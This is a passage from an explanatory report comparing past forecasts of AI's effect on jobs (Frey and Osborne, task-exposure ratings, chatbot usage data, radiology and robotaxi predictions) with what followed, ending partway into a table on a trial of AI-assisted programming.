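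2. They picked nine O*NET ratings of abilities that they expected machines to lack for longest. Three concerned dexterity and work in cramped spaces, two concerned creativity, and four concerned social skills such as persuasion.
3. They trained a statistical model on the 70 jobs to learn which combinations of the nine ratings went with a label of 1.
4. The model then gave each of 702 occupations, including the original 70, a probability of "computerisation".

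Occupations with a probability of computerisation above 70% held 47% of American jobs, and Frey and Osborne thought machines could take these over in "perhaps a decade or two". To check the model, they trained it on half of the labels, had it predict the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the labels follow a pattern in the nine ratings, but the score would have been just as high if the experts had been consistently wrong. Frey and Osborne treated the labels as imperfect, and the model's predictions contradicted some of them. For example, they had labelled waiters as safe, but the model gave waiters a 94% chance of computerisation.

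Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. Drivers, warehouse workers, office clerks and factory workers would be automated first, along with many people in sales, catering and construction. A slowdown would follow, and managers, teachers, scientists and artists would come last, because their work needs creativity or social skill. Telemarketers topped the list at 99%, while lawyers had 3.5%, writers and authors 3.8%, and developers of software applications 4.2%. The score for developers is odd, because Frey and Osborne also wrote that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable". Developers presumably rated high on originality, and the model had no other data on what programming involves.

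### Rating tasks instead of jobs

By 2023 language models could draft both text and code, and Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built a measure for them. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their raters sorted the tasks in O*NET into three classes:

- E1: a language model on its own could at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality.
- E2: a language model alone could not do this, but additional software built on top of one could.
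- E0: neither could.

An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that count as exposed, and it comes in three versions. The lowest, α, counts only E1 tasks, and the highest, ζ, counts E1 and E2 tasks equally. The middle version, β, gives E2 tasks half weight to allow for the investment that the extra software needs, though the half is a convention rather than an estimate of the software's cost. If a job has ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0, then α is 20%, β is 40% and ζ is 60%.

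People who had reviewed language models' answers for OpenAI did much of the rating, and GPT-4 rated the tasks separately. On α, the people and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time. They would have agreed about 75% of the time by picking tasks at random, because each put only about 15% of tasks in E1. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22 for α, but 0.59 for β. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their raters knew more about AI than about the occupations they were judging.

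They estimated that 80% of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19% had jobs in which at least half were. The table lists the five occupations that the human raters scored highest on β, with Frey and Osborne's results for the same occupations.

| Occupation | Tasks exposed, 2023 (β) | Probability of computerisation, 2013 | Place among 702 occupations in 2013, safest first |
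|---|---|---|---|
| Survey researchers | 84.4% | 23% | 215 |
| Writers and authors | 82.5% | 3.8% | 123 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82.4% | 38% | 265 |
| Public relations specialists | 80.6% | 18% | 201 |
| Animal scientists | 77.8% | 6.1% | 147 |

All five were among the safest two-fifths of jobs on the 2013 list. The percentages are not comparable, because Frey and Osborne asked in 2013 whether machines could replace a whole job, while Eloundou and colleagues asked in 2023 whether AI could halve the time that tasks take. A writer who still has a job but drafts everything with a chatbot would count fully towards the 2023 score but not towards the 2013 one. Frey and Osborne also considered robots, which is partly why they gave roofers 90% and restaurant cooks 96%.

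The two measures agree better on clerical work with text. GPT-4 rated more than 95% of the tasks of correspondence clerks and proofreaders as exposed, and Frey and Osborne had put the risk for these jobs at 86% and 84%. But in the 2013 measure, risk fell as wages and education rose, while in the 2023 measure, better-paid occupations were generally more exposed.

Eloundou and colleagues said they were not predicting when people would adopt language models, but they expected adoption to be "highest and most immediate" where the gain in productivity was large. This amounts to a forecast of where the models would be used first, which can be tested against usage data.

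### What happened to the jobs at risk

Frey and Osborne borrowed their general approach from studies of which jobs companies could move abroad. A prominent study of this kind classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs had healthy employment growth, according to a 2026 report by Anthropic.

The broadest check on the automation scores is the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), which covers 38 broad occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Its risk scores came from Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), which built on Frey and Osborne's expert assessment but estimated the risk for individual jobs from a survey of adults' skills. That paper put 14% of jobs at high risk. Employment grew by 18% in the safer half of the occupations and by 6% in the riskier half. Countries with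 more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth overall.

The OECD concluded that the scores were good predictors of employment growth by occupation. They did identify the slower-growing half of occupations, but the one with the highest risk score, food preparation assistants, was among the fastest-growing. The result is also weak evidence about where automation arrived, because the study measured jobs and not the use of machines. Many clerical, farming and metalworking jobs may already have been declining before 2012, in which case extending past trends would have predicted growth equally well.

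In a 2022 analysis for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), Michael Handel examined 27 occupations that widely cited works on automation use as examples. He separated those that only recent AI and robotics were likely to affect from those that older computing had probably affected too.

| Group | Growth projected in advance, 2008–18 | Actual growth, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 occupations affected mainly by recent AI and robotics | 8.7% | 13.9% |
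| 17 occupations also affected by older computing | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| All occupations | 10.1% | 6.6% |

The jobs cited as examples of the new danger from automation grew twice as fast as jobs in general, with truck driving growing by 8.9%. Handel pointed out that losing 47% of jobs in twenty years would mean a decline of about 25% a decade, and that only 15% of occupations shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018. This is a fair test of how people used the 47% figure, but it is less fair to Frey and Osborne, who wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs machines would actually take.

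Their ordering does no better on Handel's list. Figures for both risk and growth are available for 26 of the 27 occupations. The rank correlation between higher risk and slower growth is about 0.1, where 1 would mean that riskier jobs always grew more slowly. This is a rough check, because the occupations are a small sample that other writers chose and the period begins five years before the scores came out.

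Some of the apparent successes also had other causes. Telemarketing, first on Frey and Osborne's list, lost 51% of its jobs, but BLS researchers attributed this mostly to "do not call" registers and caller ID. Computer programming lost 41%, which they attributed mostly to companies moving the work abroad. By contrast, employment of interpreters and translators grew 49% during a decade of rapid progress in machine translation, as businesses needed more translation.

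Employment can rise in a job that a technology has reached and fall in one it hasn't reached. The number of labourers who move goods by hand grew by 27.5% while warehouses were installing robots, probably because online shopping was expanding.

### Records of use

Since 2025 AI companies have published data on how people use their products, so researchers can compare exposure measures with observed usage. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude models by O*NET task. Its first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), found that 37% of conversations matched tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, which employ about 3% of American workers. Frey and Osborne had expected most of these occupations to be among the last that machines would take over.

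In March 2026 Anthropic compared four reports from the index with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. It found that 97% of Claude use was on tasks rated E1 or E2, which make up about half of all tasks.

| Rating | Share of all tasks | Share of Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| E1 (language model alone) | 14–15% | 68% |
| E2 (needs extra software) | 32–42% | 29% |
| E0 (not exposed) | 44–53% | 3% |

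Across the human and GPT-4 ratings, E1 tasks got four to five times as much use as their number would suggest, while E2 tasks got somewhat less than their share. This is good evidence for the forecast that adoption would come first where the gain was large and immediate. Some of the pattern comes from the product, though, because a chat window offers a language model without the extra software that E2 tasks need. A single popular use, such as coding, can also dominate the conversation data.

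Anthropic then built its own measure, "observed exposure". A task counts as covered if language models could theoretically speed it up and there is enough work-related use of Claude for it. Automated use, where Claude does the task by itself, gets full weight, and use alongside a person gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. For example, if a worker spends half the day on a task that Claude automates, 30% on one where Claude helps, and 20% on one where nobody uses Claude, the score is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65, or 65%.

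Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers had 67%. Across computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were theoretically feasible but only 33% were covered. About 30% of workers had no coverage, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders, dishwashers and dressing room attendants. Frey and Osborne had put most cooks, and all motorcycle mechanics, bartenders and dishwashers, above their 70% line. Chatbot records can't show whether robots are doing physical work such as washing dishes, so they don't refute those scores, but they do show that this wave of AI reached other workers first.

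Observed exposure is not an independent test of the 2023 ratings, because it counts only tasks already rated feasible in 2023. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) raises this objection to a score that mixes theoretical feasibility with platform records. Anthropic also compared observed exposure with another forecast, the official job projections for 2024 to 2034. It reports that each extra ten points of exposure went with 0.6 points less projected job growth, a slight relationship that the 2023 ratings alone did not show.

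### One company's customers

Microsoft and OpenAI have published similar studies, and the uses they found differ a good deal from Claude's. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) matched 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot to the activities that make up each occupation. Interpreters and translators ranked first, as they had in the human raters' α scores, and the results across occupations correlated at about 0.7 with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. More surprisingly, passenger attendants also ranked near the top. Part of their job is giving people information, which Copilot often does. The researchers knew what people asked about but not their occupations.

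*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that programming made up only about 4% of messages on OpenAI's consumer plans, and that by mid-2025 more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Writing was the most common use at work. A forecaster with only Claude's records would conclude that AI reached programmers first, but with only ChatGPT's would probably choose office workers who write a lot.

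Each of the three datasets covers one company's customers. The Claude figures come from Anthropic, whose products are especially popular for coding, and the ChatGPT figures leave out accounts that companies buy for their staff. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, a 2026 paper on these measures, makes the same point about Anthropic's data and argues that usage records and exposure scores measure different things.

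Surveys avoid the problem by asking a sample of all workers. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combined several exposure measures into a corrected score and compared it with the share of workers who said in a 2024 survey that they used AI. It found a weak positive rank correlation of 0.28 across 333 occupations. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, report a strong correlation with answers from the same survey programme. They used a more detailed score, based on language models' ratings of 99,157 subtasks at four stages of AI progress, and looked at how much each occupation's exposure had risen since before chatbots. How well exposure predicts use therefore seems to depend a lot on how researchers build the score.

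Even a strong correlation might mean only that exposure measures pick out desk jobs. People who work at a computer, often from home, are likely to take up any new software first. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) tried to allow for this by comparing 5,762 workers within broad occupational classes, and exposure still predicted the use of software tools at work. But a class such as "professionals" includes both surgeons and web designers, so the comparison only partly separates exposure from desk work.

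The Census Bureau surveys businesses instead of workers. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to figures Fortune reported in December 2026. This pattern fits the 2023 ratings, in which information industries had high exposure and manufacturing, farming and mining had low exposure. It fits much less well with Frey and Osborne's expectation that the first wave would come in transport and production.

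### Whether integration costs explain the gaps

The largest mismatch in the 2013 list is for writers and software developers, whom Frey and Osborne ranked as safe because they thought machines would lack the necessary creativity for decades. This mistake was about feasibility and had little to do with integration costs. The AI researchers who expected robots to fold laundry before programs could write code made a similar mistake.

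The difficulty of fitting AI into existing work is a more plausible reason for the gap between what the 2023 ratings call feasible and what people use AI for. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated the task of authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not seen anyone use Claude for it. A language model could draft the authorisation, but somebody would have to connect it to the patient's record and the pharmacy's system, and a clinician would still be legally responsible. The raters came close to identifying these obstacles. The human raters and GPT-4 tended to disagree about tasks where several people would have to change their habits, where rules or norms call for a human decision, or where existing software already did the job.

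An exposure score roughly estimates only one of the five quantities in the adoption threshold model, the saving per use. The heavy use of E1 tasks fits the model, because a chatbot needs no extra software for them. The large share of programming also fits, because a developer can often run the code to find mistakes, which keeps the cost of errors low.

Other evidence makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to integration costs. Computer and mathematical workers probably have some of the lowest integration costs, yet Claude covered only a third of their tasks. They surely used other companies' products for some of the rest. The formula also gives only half weight to work that people do together with Claude, so an occupation that did all its tasks this way would still score only 50%. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) lists limited access and low demand alongside integration costs as reasons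 why people may not use AI for a suitable task. Usage records can show that nobody used Claude for a task, but not which of these reasons applies.

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates which visual tasks, such as inspecting products, would be worth automating with computer vision, given the cost of building and running each system. At the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating made up only 23% of the wages that American employers paid for tasks exposed to computer vision. One example is a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Even a perfectly accurate system would save at most 0.06 × 5 × $48,000 = $14,400 a year, much less than it would cost.

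If fifty such bakeries shared one system, the possible saving would be $720,000. Svanberg and colleagues found that automation could spread faster if suppliers sold it as a service to many firms, much as small farmers shared reapers. Their 23% figure is now mostly of historical interest because it applies to vision systems that a firm had to pay to train for one job. A general model that reads a photograph without special training removes much of that cost, but the bakery still has to fit the model's answers into its routine.

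Employment data also suggest that AI's effects don't simply follow its capabilities. Dominski and colleagues found that between 2023 and 2026 the number of workers under 30 fell most in office and customer service jobs, while the technical occupations in which AI had advanced most contributed little to the decline. They do not claim that AI caused this, but if it did, the pattern would fit the threshold model, in which the call centre adopted the technology and the hospital did not.

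### AI use inside AI companies

The companies that build AI should find it easiest to integrate into their work, because their staff understand the models and can change their own tools without a supplier's approval. If adoption depended mostly on what AI can do, its benefits should appear at these companies first.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An exposure measure that treated "AI researcher" as one occupation would not show this difference. OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, so the rates probably overstate how well the agents would do on all of the researchers'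 work.

Success rates like these matter because someone has to check the results. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and they have to do it from scratch whenever the agent fails. Delegating it saves time only if writing the instructions and checking the answer take less than three hours multiplied by the success rate. That limit is more than two hours at a 79% success rate, but only 45 minutes at 25%. The results need checking on every use, so heavy use does not eliminate that work. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which few other employers would pay.

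In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Usage at the company matched 2023 forecasts that programmers would be early users of AI, but a gain for the whole organisation was much harder to find.

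One reason may be that writing code is only part of building a model. If it takes 30% of a team's time and AI halves that, the whole project still takes 85% as long, even with no extra time spent on checking. Faster coding also doesn't shorten the wait for computing power to run experiments. DeepMind credited its best recent model's above-trend results to more computing power and investment. However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

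## Two AI forecasts followed to 2026: radiology and self-driving cars

The two best-known AI forecasts of the 2010s were that software would soon replace radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans, and that cars would soon drive themselves. Both were about places, hospitals and public roads, where AI is harder to introduce than in the companies that build it. We can now compare both forecasts with about ten years of results.

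### Hinton's forecast and its revisions

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, said at a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down, and said "people should stop training radiologists now". Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that neither of the other two AI researchers on stage objected, and that the argument seemed compelling at the time.

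Gans separates Hinton's prediction that software would do the diagnostic work from his advice about training. Hinton's expertise covered the prediction, but the advice also depended on how radiologists spend their day and how many scans patients would want. The advice left no room for the software to arrive late. A radiology residency often lasts five or six years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*), so a doctor who started one in 2016 would have been looking for work in about 2021, the earlier of Hinton's two dates.

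Hinton has since revised the forecast several times without giving it up. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that his statement had been too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong on timing but not direction (AuntMinnie, *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). At a trade fair in Berlin, he predicted that AI would be able to replace radiologists "in about five years", while the doctors did other things (heise online, *Geoffrey Hinton*). He had also said five years in 2016, much like the AI researchers who give a reasonable-sounding number of years whatever the current date. In January 2026 he told the BBC that the original five years had been off by a factor of two or maybe three, according to the summary site Stellar Moments. That would put the date between 2026 and 2031.

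Hinton gave the fullest explanation in June 2026, in the interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He called his forecast "a bad prediction" and gave two main reasons. First, cheaper reading had led to more scans instead of fewer radiologists. Second, he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who did not much like people and had found a job that consisted only of reading scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, and he predicted in the same interview that it will replace call centre workers, because demand for their help is less elastic.

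### Radiology since 2016

On the narrowest reading, part of the forecast came true within about a year. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet, a free model released in 2017, could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since built models that beat radiologists in benchmark tests on hundreds of diseases.

Many AI products for radiology are on sale. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 AI medical devices by the end of 2025, 1,094 of them in radiology. Yearly authorisations rose from about two before 2015 to 331 in 2025. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) puts the total at about 1,600 by September 2026. In the June interview, Hinton guessed that regulators had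 approved about a hundred systems for interpreting scans. Not every radiology device interprets scans, but his guess was probably several times too low.

Hospitals have adopted radiology AI less widely than regulators' lists of authorised devices suggest. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals. They found that 55% used AI to help interpret images, 73% used note-taking tools, most of them very new, and 70% used software that predicts inpatients' risks. Radiology had three-quarters of the authorised devices, but interpreting images ranked only fourth among the survey's 16 uses. A hospital counts towards the 55% even if it runs only one tool on one kind of scan. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists use AI at all, and a 2025 survey in which only 19%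 of those who had started trying it reported a high degree of success.

The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff in Rochester, Minnesota, grew by 55% to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Average pay that year was $520,000 according to Mousa, 48% more than in 2015. The average was $571,000 in a survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes. Case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The shortage extends to the technologists who operate the scanners. Jones (2026), writing with Patrick O'Donnell in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, puts the San Francisco Bay Area about 600 technologists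 short.

These figures rule out mass replacement so far. They don't show that AI created the extra demand, because the US population also aged and more Americans gained health insurance over the same years.

### Why radiologists still read the scans

Mousa's essay gives most of the proposed causes and some evidence for each.

Models often do worse on images from hospitals that didn't supply their training data. Accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points, partly because hospitals use different equipment and record data differently. Of the models authorised in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested on data from only one hospital. One radiologist described a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. This drop in performance is the best-measured of the causes, and it adds to integration costs because each hospital has to check or retrain a tool that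 already works elsewhere.

The tools are also narrow. A typical model answers one question about one type of image, so a radiologist would need to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which make up only a minority of scans. In the threshold model, this means each tool has few uses to justify its yearly cost. Broader tools are beginning to appear. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray product from DeepHealth that is built on a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). Two months later the FDA gave software that drafts whole radiology reports a special designation for promising devices, which does not permit its sale, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai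 Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

Regulators treat software that helps a doctor differently from software that works alone. The maker of an assistive tool only has to match products already on the market, and 1,376 of the 1,430 authorised devices took this streamlined route. An autonomous tool must also detect and reject images it cannot reliably assess. The first one, IDx-DR, was authorised in 2018 to screen photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, but only in adults with no earlier diagnosis of such damage and with good pictures. Some hospital managers think these rules are the main obstacle to replacing radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion piece from a vendor, quotes Mitchell Katz, the head of New York's public hospitals, as saying that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" right away.

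Europe will soon provide a test of that view. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara won the first European certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Screening programmes there have two people read every mammogram, and Vara says about 97% are normal, so the software could save a lot of reading time. But the big German study behind the certificate tested AI assisting radiologists, not working alone, and programmes can use the new mode only if their country's screening guidelines allow it. If programmes with too few radiologists still decline it once they are allowed to use it, regulation was not the main obstacle.

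Malpractice insurers are wary too. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and a single software fault could harm many patients at once. Mousa quotes standard contract language that limits coverage to readings a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells a clause titled "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR avoided this problem by promising to compensate clinics for the software's mistakes. The contract wording is good evidence that insurers worry about the risk, but it doesn't show how many hospitals would otherwise have bought autonomous software.

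Payment rules have had a large effect at least once. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, so a hospital that dropped the physician would lose the fee. Payment had the opposite effect on older mammogram software, encouraging its use. The FDA approved the software in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 it was helping to read about 74% of American mammograms, a larger share of its market than most stronger tools have reached since. Yet large studies found that it led to more biopsies or callbacks without finding more cancer, and Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

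Hinton came to accept that his forecast had not come true because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time reading scans and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. If software took over all of the reading, each radiologist could handle 1/0.64, or about 1.56 times, as many cases, so demand would have to grow by about 56% to keep the same number employed. Demand has grown that much before. Imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, when hospitals replaced film with digital images and turnaround times fell by half. But the 36% figure does not fit every radiologist. As a reader's comment under Mousa's essay points out, many now work remotely and do little except read scans. Hinton's former student was therefore not so unusual, and the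 forecast may yet prove correct for people in such jobs.

This evidence doesn't measure how much each cause contributed, and the causes interact. As long as a physician must sign the report, the software saves only part of the reading time, and checking its output uses up some of that saving. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in Knowable Magazine that even an AI that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes a person would not. Doctors don't always catch them. In a 2004 experiment with the older mammogram software, specialists who saw its prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group without the prompts found 68%.

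Gans and two other economists anticipated much of this in their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*. They examined Hinton's statement and listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing the image and overruling the machine. The economists had looked into what radiologists do all day, which Hinton later admitted not knowing.

### Promises about self-driving cars

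Car makers and ride-hailing companies made their promises with dates attached.

| Who and when | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | First robotaxi rides in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee on board |
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars with no steering wheel in ride-hailing fleets by 2021 | Argo AI, the self-driving company Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
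| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars to provide most Lyft rides within five years | Nearly all Lyft rides still had human drivers in 2021 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise sold driverless rides from 2022, and GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 more cars within a few years, enough for about a million trips a day | At least 3,600 cars in September 2026 |
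| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020 |

All of them missed their dates, most by many years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought at the time that such talk was hype, and on 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated forecasts running to 2050. He reviews the list every year, as in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022). He forecast that the first driverless taxi service in a major American city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours, would come no earlier than 2021, which was about right. He expected a service that could pick people up and drop them anywhere, even within a restricted area, no earlier than 2032. Waymo, a sister company of Google, was offering something very close to that in San Francisco by June 2024. On a plain reading, the best-known sceptic was therefore about eight years too pessimistic, though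 remote staff still help Waymo's cars. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) writes that the rate of human intervention will be the most important measure.

Critics could also judge too soon. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* described sceptics as vindicated after the authorities ordered robotaxis off San Francisco's streets. But California had suspended only Cruise, and Waymo kept operating.

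### Where the cars run

By September 2026 Waymo was serving 14 American cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. The company does not publish the size of its fleet in each place. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, a German blog post, reproduces estimates by Bloomberg, and the largest fleets were these:

| Area | Cars | Area served (km²) |
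|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 |

In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles (about 650 km²) to its robotaxi coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. More than half of Waymo's cars are in that state, so if the others are equally busy, the national total is somewhat under 100,000 trips a day, about a tenth of what Waymo envisioned in 2018. Nearly half of the miles its cars now drive in California carry no passenger, an expense that a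 test of driving ability would not measure.

Waymo opened its first driverless service to the public in October 2020 in the suburbs of Phoenix, where several conditions made it easier to start. Waymo maps every area in detail before it carries passengers, which favours a small zone with wide, regular streets. Phoenix has little rain and no snow to hide the lane markings. Arizona's governor had invited companies in 2015 to test self-driving cars, while California required permits from two agencies. Remote staff can advise a car when its software can't decide what to do, so the car doesn't need a driver on board for rare problems.

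These conditions explain where self-driving cars started better than where they spread. San Francisco is hilly, foggy and crowded, and its regulators are stricter, yet it now has the largest fleet, probably because the engineers were nearby and many residents already paid for rides. Weather still seems to matter, since only one of the 14 cities, Denver, regularly gets heavy snow.

A few forecasters named places. Ford chose Miami, Washington and Austin for its planned 2021 launch, and Waymo now serves two of the three. Brooks expected Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts, with their dense old streets, to be among the last places to get a self-driving service, no earlier than 2035, and neither has one so far. In the 2010s, nobody seems to have published a ranking of cities that could be scored now, although anyone could have compared their rainfall, street plans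 and state laws.

American companies sold robotaxi rides before driverless trucking, although trucks had been expected to come early too. Motorways look simpler than city streets, and Brooks drew up the 2018 list partly because people believed that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. The developer Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. A loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a car, and help is further away when it breaks down on a motorway.

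### Late and wrong

Until about 2020, self-driving cars were held back mainly by the technology. Several states allowed tests, and Ford and General Motors had plenty of money, but hardly any company could safely remove the driver. Since then, expansion has been slow because each new city needs its own mapping, depots and permits. Waymo's cars began serving San Antonio's airport only in October 2026 (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). In radiology, limited capability and slow rollout overlapped from the start, because software could beat doctors at detecting one finding long before it could describe a whole scan. As general models close that gap, licensing, insurance and payment become more important.

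Waymo owns its cars, employs the remote staff, takes responsibility for accidents and sells the rides, so it can replace the driver without asking a taxi firm to reorganise. A radiology software company has to persuade a hospital, and the hospital's doctors, insurers and payers can each block the change. This may be why driverless cars, in the places where they operate, have gone further than radiology software in replacing workers, even though they seemed the harder problem.

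The forecasters who missed their dates made different mistakes. Ford and General Motors correctly predicted that self-driving cars would first take hold in city ride-hailing fleets, but another company built the fleet that lasted. Hinton expected capable radiology software too soon, and so far he has been wrong about the profession, which grew. A forecast that comes true late can still do harm if people act on it. If medical schools had stopped training radiologists in 2016, patients would have faced a shortage throughout the 2020s, regardless of what AI can do by 2031.

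Both cases are famous mainly because the forecasts were wrong, so they can't show how often experts err. They also involve licensed work in which a mistake can kill, so they are weak evidence about jobs like drafting letters. Part of radiologists' protection came from rules that programmers and translators don't have, which weakens Gans's argument that radiology should reassure other workers because it looked like the job most at risk and has thrived. The evidence on robotaxis comes largely from a single company, whose parent, Alphabet, could afford to lose money on it for more than a decade. Even a forecaster who knew everything about the technology in 2016 would have had to guess that Alphabet would keep funding robotaxis and General Motors would not.

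## Trials that compared expected benefits with measured ones

Hinton and the car makers made forecasts about whole industries, years ahead, so it is hard to tell how much of their error came from the technology and how much from insurers, regulators and city streets. Some trials of AI tools allow a cleaner test. Researchers ask people how much a tool will help with particular work, give it to a random half of the workers or tasks, and measure the difference. The forecast and the result concern the same version of the tool, so technical progress in between can't explain a gap. Forecasters who already know what the tool can do mostly have to guess how well it will fit into the work, which is where integration costs arise.

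Forecasts have to be collected before the results are known, because people who know a result tend to think they would have predicted it. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes how the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt set up a website to collect predictions of research results in advance, partly to avoid this hindsight bias.

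In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) compared forecasts with results for 66 projects and found that people overestimated the effects on average. Experts in the field were no more accurate than others, and more confident people were less accurate. Some overestimation is therefore normal in any trial, so a modest overestimate of an AI tool's benefits is weak evidence that people misjudge AI in particular.

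### A slowdown that nobody expected

The best-known trial of this kind is by METR, the group that measures AI models' time horizons. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source software projects. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The trial had four steps:

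1. Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as faults to fix, each taking up to about two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each job would take with AI and without it.
3. A random draw decided whether the developer could use AI for that job.
4. The developer did the work, usually recording the screen, and reported the time taken, including any changes that a reviewer asked for.

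The developers completed 246 tasks. They were allowed to use AI on 136 of them, and for those they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Becker and colleagues also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, and paid them more for closer forecasts. The table converts the percentages into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

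| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before each task | 24% less | 76 |
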